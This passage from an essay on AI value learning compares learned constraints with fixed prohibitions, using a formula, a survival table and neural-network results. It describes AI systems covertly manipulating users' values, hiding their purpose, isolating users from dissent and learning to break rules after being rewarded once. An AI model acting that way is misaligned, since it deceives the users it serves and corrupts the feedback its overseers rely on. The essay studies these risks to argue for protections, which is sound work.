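In a 2023 series of essays, the researcher Nora Ammann instead distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values by how they come about. On this view, it matters whether the person can notice what is happening, reflect on it and change course. That could distinguish Bob from Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, even though their scores were identical. Diana knows that the trainer is nudging her and why, and she can tell it to stop. Bob lacks that control if the system hides its purpose from him or cuts him off from people who disagree.

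Deciding what makes a process legitimate is still a value judgement. But people who disagree about religion or music may agree that nobody should secretly change their views on either, so designers need agreement on far fewer questions.

The case for accurate readings also depends very little on what a person values, because good evidence will usually help a learner serve them whatever they want. This argument supports protecting the evidence, but not every protection people might want. On its own, it wouldn't rule out the forceful interrogation that Everitt and colleagues warned about, if the answers were accurate.

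### Rules that experience can't change

Designers can build a constraint in permanently or let the system learn it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares these options in a model where many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule. Each time, the environment rewards one action, and only the copies that chose it reproduce.

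A learning agent starts with a belief equivalent to α past rewards for the task and β for following the rule. After n further rewards for following the rule, it breaks the rule with probability

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

This falls with experience but never reaches zero. A prohibition is the limit as β goes to infinity. The table sets α to 1 and also includes an agent that starts 99% certain the rule has no exceptions.

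| Agent | Expected violations in 139 encounters, if the rule is always right | Task-only rewards that reverse its behaviour | Chance that 100 copies survive 139 encounters, if the rule is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with β = 1 | 4.5 | 100 | 92% |
| Learner with β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 10,099 | 0.1% |
| Learner 99% certain of the rule | 0.010 | 100 | 4% |
| Prohibition | 0 | Never reverses | 0.1% |

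The third column assumes that the agent receives 100 rewards for following the rule before it enters an environment that rewards only the task. A single reward for breaking the rule is enough to corrupt the learner that began 99% certain, because it proves that exceptions exist. From then on, that learner behaves like the first one. In value learning, one thumbs-up from a flattered user could have the same effect.

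A prohibition can't be corrupted like this, but it also can't be corrected through learning if it is wrong. The low survival rates in the last column partly reflect the model's harsh assumption that a copy which refuses a rewarded task leaves no descendants. If such copies can still reproduce somewhat, always following a rule may be best even when the rule is occasionally wrong. Brennan and colleagues recommend prohibitions for specific situations where the right conduct is well established and violations do serious harm. They recommend learning where human judgements are uncertain or may change.

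They also trained small neural networks in a version of this environment. One that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 task-only lessons in each situation. Otherwise identical networks that trained on only the latest experience broke it more than 97% of the time after about four such lessons. A company that lets its system learn restraint would therefore have to preserve that restraint through later training.

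Limits on a system's influence over people are particularly hard to learn reliably, because the evidence comes from the people being influenced. A system that makes its users enjoy manipulation will receive more and more evidence that manipulation is acceptable. Rules against lying to users or preventing them from leaving are therefore good candidates for prohibitions set in advance. They are fairly easy to state, seldom wrong, and protect the evidence a system needs to learn everything else. The amount of influence people welcome from a tutor or therapist varies too much to fix in advance. Even the prohibitions will sometimes be mistaken, and the system can't discover this itself, so people it hasn't influenced need the power to change them.
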